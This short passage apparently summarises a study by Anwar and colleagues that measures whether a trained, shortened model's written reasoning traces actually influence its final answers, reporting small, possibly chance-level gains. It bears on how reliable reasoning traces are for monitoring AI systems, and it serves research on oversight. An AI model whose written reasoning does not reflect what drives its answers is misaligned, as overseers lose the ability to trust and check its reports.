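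Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. After the training, 41.9% of the shortened model's traces on GPQA-Diamond had at least one, compared with 37.4% before, a difference small enough to be chance. On the safety tests, the traces predicted the response better after training but had no more measurable influence on it. The researchers say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training, particularly as models get better at reasoning without writing.
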